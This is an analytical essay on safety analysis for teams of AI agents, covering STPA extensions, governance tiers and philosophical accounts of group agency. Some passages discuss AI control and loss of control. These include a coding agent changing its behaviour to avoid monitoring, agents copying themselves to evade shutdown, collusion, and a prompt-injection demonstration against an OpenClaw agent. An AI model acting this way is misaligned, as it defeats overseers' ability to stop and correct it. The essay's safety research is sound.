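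Which rows are unsafe depends on the context, as with a single controller. If the company that supplies the checkout software closes the hole itself, it is safe to have no fix live, and only the last row is still unsafe.

This kind of table leaves out timing, so Kopeikin and colleagues separately list the orders in which controllers can start and stop their actions. Suppose the shop wants to replace agent A's fix with agent B's. If agent A withdraws its fix 40 seconds before agent B deploys, the hole is open during that time. If agent B deploys 40 seconds before agent A withdraws, both fixes are live at once. The service is safe before and after the switch but not during it, so the shop may need to stop taking payments until the switch is complete.

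Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, organises the search around gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. The first row of the table shows a gap, which can arise because neither agent has permission to act or because each leaves the job to the other. The last row shows an overlap, and the switch between fixes is a transfer.

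A mismatch can be harder to see, because every job has someone assigned to it. In one form, one agent has the authority to do something while another is responsible for the outcome. The NASA slides *Enabling novel collaborative control paradigms for HMT in eVTOL* (2025) describe this form for pilots and automation in electric aircraft that take off vertically. The shop would have such a mismatch if only agent A could deploy fixes but agent B was answerable for correct payments. Agent B would then have to keep watching agent A and asking what it was about to do. The slides identify this extra monitoring and communication as a drawback. Their example is a proposed automatic hover mode for when the aircraft stops relying on its wings.

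### How controllers work together

After finding an unsafe combination, the analyst has to explain how it could happen, which depends on how the controllers work together. Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, added steps to STPA for this purpose. In his version, STPA-Coordination, the analyst considers four ways in which coordination can be flawed and nine elements that it needs. Johnson tried it on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, and found dangerous situations that the official hazard analysis had missed. He also adapted the approach to accident investigation and applied it to a 2003 case in which a US Patriot missile battery fired on friendly forces.

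The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment later used Johnson's extension on a five-day course for drone operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) describes how trainees took turns as mission operator and vehicle operator while managing up to three drones. Trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether they had received an order or a message from an equal, particularly when swapping roles, and this delayed tasks. Frequent alerts led them to miss some cues, and they were unsure whether a drone would continue a task.

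Stensrud and colleagues did the analysis because observers on the course had already noticed confused roles and mismatches between what operators intended and what drones did. They say the method made the analysis more complete than an informal one could have been. However, because these problems were already known, the study is better evidence that the method can turn known problems into design requirements than that it can discover unknown ones.

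Kopeikin built his version, STPA-Teaming, around nine patterns of collaboration, which he calls dynamics. The examples in the table are variations on the online shop.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate without one commanding the other | Agent A tells agent B that it is about to deploy |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of another's loop | Agent B watches for payment errors after agent A deploys |
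| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent | Both agents have the same record of which fix is live |
| Shared authority | Several controllers can give the same command | Either agent can withdraw either fix |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a command over to another | Agent A hands deployment over to agent B |
| Dynamic authority | The commands a controller can give change during operation | During an attack, only agent B can deploy |
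| Dynamic hierarchy | The ranking of controllers changes | Agent B takes charge of agent A in an emergency |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The shop adds a third agent |
| Dynamic connectivity | The links between controllers, or to the process, change | The agents' message channel goes down |

The analyst also records more general features of the group, such as whether its members are people or machines, whether their aims conflict, and whether they exchange messages or only observe each other. The analyst also notes whether the same designers built the controllers to work together or the controllers first interact in operation. Agents from different suppliers, for example, might each have a different rule about who acts first.

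To explain how both fixes could end up live, the analyst starts with the controllers themselves. Agent A might have a rule that it must deploy within a minute of any alert. She then considers the dynamics. Agent B might have joined last week, after someone wrote agent A's instructions, or the message channel might be down, so that each agent hears nothing from the other and assumes it is idle. Finally, she considers causes that also affect single controllers, such as a status page that updates only every five minutes. These causes are worth separating, even though they all lead to the same two live fixes, because a new rule for agent A wouldn't fix a stale status page.

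Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, in systems ranging from formation flights to drone light shows. They found the dynamics in systems that engineers are now designing, and systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying. They caution that their sample doesn't represent all systems, but the pattern fits their reason for developing the method, which is that people want machines to collaborate as human teams do and engineers can't yet show that the results are safe.

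There is some evidence that the extension finds problems that would otherwise be missed. Kopeikin applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and identified causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The earlier analysis is a useful benchmark, but Kopeikin invented the extension and probably applied it more thoroughly than others would, and some of the extra causes may never matter in flight. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied it to laser links between aircraft, which work only if both aircraft have a clear line of sight and point accurately. She found scenarios in which poor coordination would break the link. Her work shows that a second analyst could follow the procedure, but she had the same supervisor as Kopeikin, and the system was still an early concept with no record of real problems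 to compare with her scenarios.

### Merging controllers into one box

With *n* controllers that each have *m* yes-or-no commands, there are 2 to the power *nm* combinations of commands. Two controllers with two commands each have 16 combinations, while nine such controllers have 262,144. The analyst has to judge each combination in every relevant context, and the order of events adds more cases. Kopeikin's algorithm groups details together to keep the number of combinations manageable and automates part of the search.

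The simplest way to shorten the list is to draw several controllers as one. Suppose the online shop now has nine agents, each with its own fix, and exactly one fix must be live. If the analyst groups eight agents as a "team" and asks only whether the team has a fix live, she is back to two controllers and four combinations, which still cover all 512 possibilities.

| Team of eight | Ninth agent | Possibilities in this row | Safe possibilities |
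|---|---|---|---|
| No fix live | Not live | 1 | 0 |
| No fix live | Live | 1 | 1 |
| At least one fix live | Not live | 255 | 8 |
| At least one fix live | Live | 255 | 0 |

The third row is safe only if exactly one of the eight agents has deployed its fix. In the other 247 possibilities, two or more of the team's fixes are live together. An analyst who treats the team as one worker with one fix will still mark the row safe. Merging the eight agents preserves the gap and the overlap between the team and the ninth agent, but hides every overlap within the team.

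The analyst can treat the team as one controller if she writes down the assumption that it never has more than one fix live, and later checks whether anything inside the team makes this true. The check covers the team's 256 internal combinations, which brings the total to 260 rows, about half as many as before. If she instead divides the nine agents into three groups of three, she has only 32 rows to examine, eight for the combinations among the groups and eight for those inside each group.

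Treating each group as one controller works here because the other groups need to know only whether it has a live fix. If only the second and seventh agents' fixes clashed, the analyst would need to know which agent's fix was live, and a yes or no for each group would not show that. An analyst can therefore merge a group of controllers safely when the hazards outside the group depend only on the few facts that the merged model keeps about it, and when she checks the hazards inside the group separately.

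In practice, analysts usually merge controllers because they don't yet have the details. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before engineers have settled the design. In their main example, an aircraft's wheel-braking system starts as a single box. They then "zoom in" and add an automatic brake control unit, which the flight crew can switch off. They zoom in again to show two controllers inside that unit, one that decides when to brake automatically on landing and one that operates the hydraulics. At each stage, they give the new controllers responsibilities and identify the feedback these require.

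Drawing a flight crew as one box can also hide hazards until the analyst models its members separately. With the Tupolev's crew in one box, for example, an analyst would see that the crew received a command to climb and kept descending, but not that the copilot pointed out the command and the captain overruled him. Drawing the Norwegian drone operators as one box would also hide their confusion over orders, because the messages passed between people in the same box.

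None of this requires the merged controllers to form an agent. If a software lock ensures that only one of eight fixes is live, the analyst can treat the eight agents as one controller for this purpose, even if each is trying to get its own fix accepted.

### Applications to AI developers and teams of agents

Most work that applies STPA to AI deals with simpler arrangements. Barrett and colleagues' tables of possible causes for a simple loop can help with each link between a person and an agent, but they don't cover two agents that misread each other or collude. Barrett and colleagues suggest collecting typical control structures and writing a table of causes for each. A structure with several agents would be an obvious addition.

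When a system has no single controller, it is less clear why analysts should draw its control structure. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar question about very advanced AI that nobody can control. They answer that trying to draw the control structure can show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it. The same answer seems reasonable for a group of agents, since a diagram of many agents acting on one process with nobody above them at least shows that a controller is missing. It doesn't show whether the group would settle into safe behaviour without one, as markets do on most days.

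In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three methods to analyse how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop a coding agent's changes in time, even with safeguards in place. They studied a composite company, based on developers' public documents and regulations, that develops AI and lets its own coding agent change its software. They assumed the company already had safeguards such as restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code.

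The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method for finding gaps in a written plan before there is a working system to inspect. Carlucci and colleagues compiled the plan from the public documents, set out its control structure in 21 rows, and found about 50 points about completeness and consistency in them. For example, the plan included the power to pause or restrict the AI but didn't specify who held it. It also named someone who could expand the AI's use, but no one who could cut it back. Real companies may have filled such gaps without saying so, and the researchers present them as gaps in what outsiders can verify.

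A later STPA analysis of the same company covered six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the coding agent. One unsafe action was stopping the agent only after it had done damage. This could happen because the warning arrived late, or because the staff recognised the danger immediately but had to wait for approval under a procedure that was too slow even when everyone followed it.

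The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), starts from activities rather than controllers. The analyst asks how ordinary variations in several activities could combine to cause harm even if each activity stays within its acceptable range. Carlucci and colleagues described six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it and monitoring the agent, and found four patterns. In one, the same policies govern all the safeguards, so pressure to work faster weakens them together. In another, the company upgrades the model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. In the other two, checks lose their independence, either because reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code or because the agent's earlier work gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work.

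FRAM is useful for groups because it can reveal a danger even when no single action is clearly unsafe. But it's meant for observing actual work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions to work from. It also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately changes its behaviour to avoid monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest many of the scenarios and patterns, and they describe the results as candidates for a real company to check. They didn't rank these candidates because the public record has no data on how often they occur.

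The study's STPA diagram has a single box for the coding agent. The model is deliberately simple because a full one would have been too dense for an exploratory study. But if the company ran many copies of the agent at once, that box would represent all of them, and the diagram couldn't show two copies undoing each other's changes or one copy approving another's code.

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements easy to check rather than eliminate them. Competent analysts can differ on whether to draw a group as one controller, which is another reason not to assume that a single box in the diagram represents a single agent.

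The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has looked directly at groups of AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider teams in which one organisation sets up and deploys every agent. For example, when a company hires someone, a personnel agent might have to work with one agent that provides computer access and another that sets up pay. Even under these favourable conditions, they warn, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways in which such teams can fail:

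- One agent's error spreads through the others. The personnel agent records the wrong job, and the new employee gets the wrong access and the wrong salary.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information as they pass it on, or get stuck in a loop of messages.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, which the report calls monoculture collapse.
- Agents go along with each other's mistakes instead of checking independently.
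- An agent acts on false assumptions about what another agent knows, wants or is going to do.
- Each agent sensibly pursues its own objective, and the combined result is bad for the organisation.

Much of this is easy to describe in STPA's terms. False assumptions about another agent are a faulty process model, and lost messages are missing feedback or failed coordination. The main difference is that an STPA analyst looks for dangerous combinations, however rarely they occur, while Reid and colleagues also want to measure how likely the failures are. They therefore recommend starting with simulations and exposing the team to real consequences only in stages. They leave each organisation to assess the severity of failures, and they concentrate on agents that are unreliable rather than deceptive. A team whose members colluded against the organisation would need a different analysis.

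Monoculture collapse doesn't fit as neatly, because it requires no interaction. Suppose three agents using the same model review a contract separately and all miss the same harmful clause. An analyst should count their reviews as little more than one. In a control diagram, one box would be more accurate than three, which would suggest that the company has three independent checks. However, a shared blind spot is not evidence that the agents share a goal.

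## Common authority over the members

One proposed criterion for treating a group as a single controlled whole is common authority, which means that some person or body can constrain, change or stop every member. This matters because somebody has to be able to impose the requirements that a hazard analysis produces. If the online shop's two agents must never have fixes live at the same time, the shop can install a lock, because it runs both agents and the server. That would be harder if the second agent belonged to a supplier and ran on the supplier's computers. An analyst can check for common authority by finding out who sets the agents' instructions and who can switch them off, without knowing what the agents are trying to do.

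### Systems made of independent systems

Engineers dealt with systems that lacked a common authority long before there were AI agents. Air defences and the internet, for example, both consist of large systems that different people built and run. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) defines a system of systems by two kinds of independence. Its parts are operationally independent if they would still be useful after the whole was taken apart, and managerially independent if they actually run separately, at least partly for their own purposes.

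An air defence network is a system of systems if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate by themselves. It would not be one if a single body bought and ran all of it and removed whatever let the parts work alone. A missile isn't one either, because its motor and sensor are no use alone. Maier rejects complexity and geographical spread as criteria, since neither changes how much of the whole a designer controls. A network aboard one warship can raise the same problems as one spread across a country.

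In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, Sommerville reads the second condition strictly, to mean that separate organisations manage the parts under their own rules. Maier's examples fit a looser reading, since they include air defences whose parts belong to different units of one military command. The looser reading suits AI agents better, because two departments of one company can each deploy agents that the other can't change.

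Systems of systems differ in how much power the centre has. Engineers now use a scale of four types (the hospital example is invented).

| Type | What the centre can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Run the parts for a central purpose, although they could operate alone | Most air defence networks |
| Acknowledged | Set objectives and manage the whole, but change the parts only by agreement | Hospitals that keep their own record systems and fund a manager to connect them |
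| Collaborative | Propose standards that the parts follow more or less voluntarily | The internet |
| Virtual | Nothing, because there is no central management or agreed purpose | A national economy |

Maier had only three types, and the acknowledged type was added later. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, credits the full scale to Maier, to Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) and to an international standard. Most real cases mix the types and can change over time. The internet, for example, began as a directed project of a US government research agency and became collaborative as the agency's control faded.

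A good test of whether a system is directed or collaborative is whether anyone can make a part act against its own interests. Maier thinks the designer of a directed system can do this, up to a point, but that it is unlikely to happen in a collaborative one. Designers who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will rely on cooperation that they can't compel. He warns that procedures that hold one military service together may fail between services. The coalition force over Iraq had this problem between its Army and Air Force crews, although it was formally a directed system because it had one commander.

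National space agencies built the parts of the International Space Station with considerable independence, but the parts could do little alone, and the station needed one particular Russian component to stay in orbit. NASA had limited means of making sure that component arrived on time. A company faces a similar difficulty when its agents need a supplier's agent to finish a job but the company can't command that agent.

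Maier supports his two conditions mainly with examples like these, and he concedes that the evidence for dividing systems of systems into types is much less clear. The types are still useful as a warning to designers who assume they have more power than they do.

### Drawing the boundary by control

Maier's test depends on who manages each part, while the test Erik Hollnagel and David Woods give in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) depends on what the system can control. People and machines that together keep a process under control, such as a driver and a car, form a joint cognitive system. To decide whether something belongs inside the system's boundary, the analyst asks whether it matters to keeping the process under control and whether the system can control it.

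The brakes pass both tests because they matter and the driver can control them, so they are inside the system. Ice on the road matters a lot, but the driver can't control it, so it belongs to the environment. The driver can control the car's radio, but it hardly matters, so the analyst may include it or leave it out. Anything that fails both tests stays outside. The results depend on which system the analyst is studying. A road authority can grit the roads, so the state of the road surface is partly inside its boundary.

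When a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the rule puts the sales agent in the environment, however many messages the two exchange. Maier's test also separates them. The two approaches are more likely to disagree when someone has authority on paper but can't use it. The senior officer on the AWACS over Iraq had the right to refuse permission for an attack, but the F-15 pilots fired without asking. An analyst who drew the boundary by rank would count the attack as under the officer's control, while one who followed Hollnagel and Woods would ask whether the officer could have stopped it in time.

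The rule is slightly circular, because the analyst needs some idea of the system before she can ask what it controls. In practice, she can start with whoever is responsible for the process and work outwards. The result also doesn't show that the system has goals of its own. When a driver and a car form a joint cognitive system, for example, the driver chooses the destination.

### Three tiers of governance for AI agents

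The Gradient Institute's 2025 work covered teams run by one organisation. Its broader study for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts groups of AI agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. ServiceNow's coordinator agent, for example, directs specialised agents across a company's departments. An analyst can assume that the company is able to set each agent's objectives and permissions, read all the logs, and test all the agents together before using them.

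A company with authority over a group of agents may not have made full use of it, and may lack a working way to intervene. If someone shuts down a coordinator agent, the agents it launched may keep running unseen unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the signal down the chain and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Human reviewers can also fall so far behind the agents that they approve requests by reflex.

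Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that bind them all. In a marketplace that Amazon governs, for example, big retailers use automated systems that reprice goods many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. The analyst can assume common rules and shared infrastructure, but she can't assume that one retailer can inspect another's agent or that the agents have compatible goals. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to international aviation, where a shared framework makes flights between countries routine. Such a framework can still be faulty. The one in place at Überlingen had documents that were inconsistent about when a pilot could manoeuvre against a TCAS command.

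In open environments, no common body governs the agents that meet. OpenClaw, an open-source program released in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in to flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage accounts across the web. Nobody keeps a list of the other agents that these agents may deal with. The analyst can assume only that each deployer governs its own agents and that some deployers may have adopted voluntary standards.

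Moving down the tiers removes controls that the analyst might have relied on.

| Task | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a dangerous group | The organisation can stop every agent | Each member stops its own agents, and the shared platform can suspend agents or pause activity | Each deployer can stop only its own agents |
| Trace what happened | One set of logs covers the group | Separate logs need shared identities to connect them | Many agents have no identity that others can verify |
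| Test the whole group | The organisation tests all the agents together | Members test jointly if their agreement requires it | A deployer can only simulate the strangers its agents may meet |
| Undo an action | The organisation restores an earlier state | Members depend on cooling-off periods and dispute procedures | No shared body can order a reversal |

One of Reid and colleagues' examples shows what is lost between the first two tiers. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, the manager could cancel the order. But because another organisation has accepted the deal, the company has to use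 the marketplace's dispute process. A better purchasing agent would have checked its limit again before committing, and the marketplace could have required a cooling-off period.

The main difference between federated and open environments is that in open ones, no one can watch and interrupt the whole group from one place. A marketplace can look for suspicious patterns across all its sellers and suspend those involved. On the open web, no single platform handles all the agents' interactions, so no operator sees enough to do this. Excluding a badly behaved agent also works poorly if it can return under a new name.

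A group of agents can lack a common authority, or have one that observers can't see. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. If a thousand agents recommend the same seller, one person may control them all.

A group can also change tier without anyone intending it. If a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends her own agent, the group now includes an agent the company doesn't govern. Attackers can cause the same change deliberately. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. An analyst therefore needs to know both who deployed a group's members and which outside agents the group can reach.

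The tiers are a framework for thinking about risk, and the evidence for them is uneven. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in several industries and found in mid-2026 that few were deliberately connecting agents, with coding the main exception. Some of the problems they describe for open environments, such as agents taking over the registries and reputation systems they use, have not yet appeared at scale. The differences in who can act are much better established, because they follow from who owns and runs the agents.

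### Authority without a common goal

An analyst can use the tiers to identify who can intervene, but common authority doesn't make a group one agent. For example, a company might run two agents with conflicting aims, one that attacks its network and one that defends it, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company can rewrite or stop either agent at any time, but someone predicting the next move would still do better to assume two opponents than one agent with a single aim.

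Conflict can also arise without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily allowance for using an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever doing so helps with its own task, and none has a reason to hold back. The team uses up the allowance long before it resets, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. You would expect a single agent trying to complete all the tasks to ration the allowance.

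The organisation could prevent the stall by giving each agent a quota. Authority can help a group act as one, because whoever has it can change the members until their actions fit together. But the quotas would work even if each agent still tried to get as much of the allowance as it could.

A defender of the criterion could reply that a governed group does have a goal, namely its owner's, because the owner will correct any agent that works against it. This fairly describes some closely supervised teams, but it predicts the group's behaviour only where the owner notices a problem and acts in time. The agents in the example use up their allowance before anyone steps in. It also matters whether the owner is part of the group. A driver can steer and stop every part of a car, but that doesn't give the car goals of its own. If the owner is outside the group, full authority over it makes the group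 look more like a controlled process than an agent. If the owner is inside, the larger group of owner and agents may be an agent, but that would depend on how they make decisions together and not only on the owner's authority.

### Acting as one with nobody in charge

A group can also act as one without common authority. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes systems whose agents pursue their own goals while coordinating on the goals of the whole, and gives businesses and animal colonies as examples. A business usually has someone who can dismiss or redirect its members, but an ant colony does not.

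A shoal of fish can move as one without a leader. Suppose each fish swims more slowly in shade and stays close to its neighbours. When one edge of the shoal enters a shady patch, the fish there slow down, the rest swing round them, and the whole shoal turns towards the shade. No fish has compared the two sides, and none could have ordered or prevented the turn. You could predict the shoal's path quite well by assuming that it wants shade, but someone who knew the two rules could predict it too, so it is debatable whether the shoal is an agent.

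Suppose a company's ten agents work together closely enough to qualify as a collective agent. The company then collapses and the only person with the passwords disappears, but the servers are paid for until the end of the year, and the agents carry on exactly as before. No one has authority over them any more, but whatever made them a collective agent is still there. Common authority therefore isn't necessary for collective agency.

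This matters for safety because people would most want to know the goals of a group that nobody can stop. Reid and colleagues discuss the possibility that agents could copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and so outlast the task they were deployed for. An analyst who treated a group as an agent only after finding its owner would exclude this case by definition.

Reid and colleagues consider "emergent collective agency" a particular risk in open environments, where nobody governs the whole. They define it as a population having new capabilities or goals that no member has, but a group can gain a capability without gaining a goal. For example, four people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, and this doesn't give the group a goal of its own.

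### What authority does settle

Common authority tells the analyst whether a control structure extends over the whole group and who could carry out her requirements. She has to be precise about the kind of authority, because the powers to constrain, change and stop can belong to different people. In the 2010 market crash, the exchange could pause trading but couldn't rewrite the program that was selling. A marketplace can likewise suspend a retailer's pricing agent, but only the retailer can give the agent new instructions. Each requirement has to go to someone with the right power. (Who is legally responsible for a failure is a separate matter.)

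Control over a shared resource can sometimes substitute for authority over the agents that use it. Suppose several companies' agents draw water from one reservoir. A company that tells its agents to use less may just leave more for the others, so voluntary restraint is unlikely to last. Reid and colleagues suggest enforcing quotas or prices through the infrastructure that everyone uses. The reservoir's operator can then protect the water supply even if it cannot change any of the agents.

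In an open environment, some requirements have nobody to carry them out. For example, an analyst may conclude that someone must be able to halt a harmful instruction spreading through agents on many platforms. No single operator can do that, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone else's business in the attempt. The analyst can still ask each deployer to limit what its own agents may do, or advise against deploying them. If she merged all the agents into one box on her diagram, it would not show that they lack a common controller.

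We can know exactly who can intervene in a group of agents without knowing the group's goals. Suppose every pricing agent in a marketplace raises prices during the same week. The agents might be responding separately to higher costs, or they might have settled into a pattern that keeps prices high for all of them. The marketplace could suspend them in either case.

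## Philosophical conditions for a group agent

An analyst who wants to find out whether a marketplace's pricing agents share a goal needs an account of when a group, and not just its members, has goals and beliefs. Philosophers have developed several such accounts, mostly with companies, courts and small groups of friends in mind. Some concern how a group reaches decisions and acts on them, and others concern what the members intend and know about one another.

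### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the account closest to an engineer's view. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they hold that something is an agent if and only if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it.

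These conditions concern what a state does, whatever it is made of. In a company, a line in the board's minutes can function as a belief, but only if people act on it. Suppose the minutes record that a supplier is unreliable. The record functions as a belief if the company's buyers then order elsewhere, and return to the supplier after better delivery figures lead the board to change its mind.

List does not count pedestrians who happen to be on the same street as a group agent, nor workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. He thinks the agents in those cases are still the individuals, even if they share intentions. But the members of a group agent can disagree deeply about its direction, as long as the group's overall behaviour makes sense only if we treat it as an agent. A team of AI agents may therefore still be a group agent even if two of its members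 are in conflict.

### Intending something together

Michael Bratman starts with smaller and less formal groups, such as two people painting a house. In the core of Bratman's account, which Pettit (2003) summarises in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, each person intends that they paint the house, and each intends this because the other does too. Both know all this, know that the other knows it, and so on. Bratman also requires each to intend that their detailed plans fit together. If one wants red walls and the other blue, they can still share the intention to paint the house, but not if each is set on getting their own colour whatever the other does. The requirement that the intentions interlock excludes the case of a kidnapper who intends that he and his victim go to San Francisco together, with the victim in the boot of the car.

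Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones. Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, an essay from 1990, argues that this can't be done because "we intend to do this" expresses a basic attitude that no sum of individual intentions can capture. Ludwig recounts Searle's example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends only to get to the shelter. A theatre company rehearsing a scene could make exactly the same movements, but each actor would be doing their part in something they were doing together. Raimo Tuomela similarly distinguishes acting for private reasons from acting as a group member for the group's reasons.

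Searle places a "we" attitude in the head of each individual, so it doesn't require a group mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of two claims: that collective intentions don't reduce to individual ones, and that they still belong to individuals.

Pettit thinks an agent has to keep its judgements and intentions reasonably consistent as it learns more, so the kind of mutual awareness Bratman describes isn't enough to make a group an agent. He also thinks majority voting can't guarantee this consistency. A club's members could be fully aware of one another's intentions and agree that the club intends whatever most of them vote for on the day, and the club could still commit itself to one thing in March and something incompatible in June.

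### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the problem with a case from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
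| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. If the court follows the majority on all three questions, it holds that the defendant broke a valid contract and isn't liable. It can avoid this by voting only on liability, which clears him, or by voting on the two premises and drawing the conclusion, which makes him liable. List and Pettit call the general problem a discursive dilemma. A group must either risk contradicting itself or sometimes overrule a majority.

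Another of their examples shows a starker conflict. Three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so if the company bases its decision on those votes, it will adopt a plan that every member opposes.

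A group can avoid the problem on a particular day by voting on one question and never discussing reasons. Pettit argues that it will still meet the problem over time. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes, and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would do the reverse, and the third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each has a workable budget, but the party votes by two to one for lower taxes than its spending needs, on all three occasions getting a different majority. (The example assumes that the government won't borrow the difference.)

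Pettit argues that a group that wants to be effective must let its past judgements overrule its present majority at least some of the time. To pursue a purpose, a group has to make judgements about how to achieve it. As these accumulate, they will eventually imply an answer to a new question, and the current majority may want the opposite answer. If the group follows the majority anyway, its actions can't all serve the same purpose, and supporters and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. It can sometimes withdraw an earlier commitment instead, but if it always did so, nobody could rely on its commitments.

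### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, *P* and *Q*, along with "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. They assume that each member's judgements are complete (accepting every proposition on the list or its negation), consistent (never accepting both) and deductively closed (accepting anything on the list that follows from what the member already accepts). No rule for combining these judgements can guarantee that the group's judgements are also complete, consistent and closed while meeting three further conditions:

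- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The judges' votes show why this is impossible for three people. Let *P* be "there was a valid contract" and *Q* be "he broke it". *P*, *Q* and "not both *P* and *Q*" each have two supporters, who for "not both" are judges 1 and 2. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it must also accept "*P* and *Q*", which follows from *P* and *Q* but contradicts "not both". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", because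 it has rejected "not both". It must then accept *P*, which it has also rejected.

The same argument applies to larger groups with an odd number of members. Adding a pair of members, one who accepts both *P* and *Q* and one who rejects both, gives each of the three propositions one more supporter. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "*P* and *Q*" while half reject it. The proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

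Real groups keep their views consistent by giving something up. List and Pettit point out that majority voting produces consistent views in a group with an odd number of members if their views line up along a single scale, because the group's views are then those of the member in the middle. A group can also give one member the final say, treat some questions as premises and derive its other answers from them, or sometimes leave a question open.

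Teams of AI agents can use any of these methods. Agents that run on the same model may think enough alike for their majority views to be consistent, and a coordinator agent can settle any disagreements. In a team like that, the group's view is also the view of some member, so an analyst could predict it by studying that member. With a checklist, however, the group can act against the view of every member. Suppose three agents may release new software if it has been tested, can be withdrawn and doesn't expose customers' data, and they vote on each item separately. Like the workers, each could object to a different item and consider the release unsafe, but every item would pass by two votes to one and the team would go ahead. An analyst who asked each agent whether the release was safe would get three correct warnings, but would wrongly predict that the team would hold the software back.

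### How far the group's views depend on its members'

List and Pettit infer that a group's attitude on a question is not, in general, a simple function of its members' attitudes on the same question. In a second court, judges 1 and 2 both think that the defendant did what he is accused of but that there was no valid contract, and judge 3 again thinks he is liable. As before, two judges vote against liability and one for it. But a court that reasons from its premises now finds him not liable, because two of the three judges think there was no valid contract. To work out such a court's view on liability, you need to know what the judges think about the other questions.

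*Group Agency* draws the stronger conclusion that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this doesn't follow. A group's belief might depend quite directly on its members having a weaker attitude than belief to the same proposition, such as being willing to go along with it. The two judges who think the first defendant isn't liable might still accept liability as the ruling that the court's procedure requires.

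This objection is persuasive, at least for prediction. Someone who knows the judges' votes and the procedure can calculate the ruling without assigning the court any goal. The theorem usefully shows that polling members on the final question can mislead, but this can also be true of a group that is not a collective agent.

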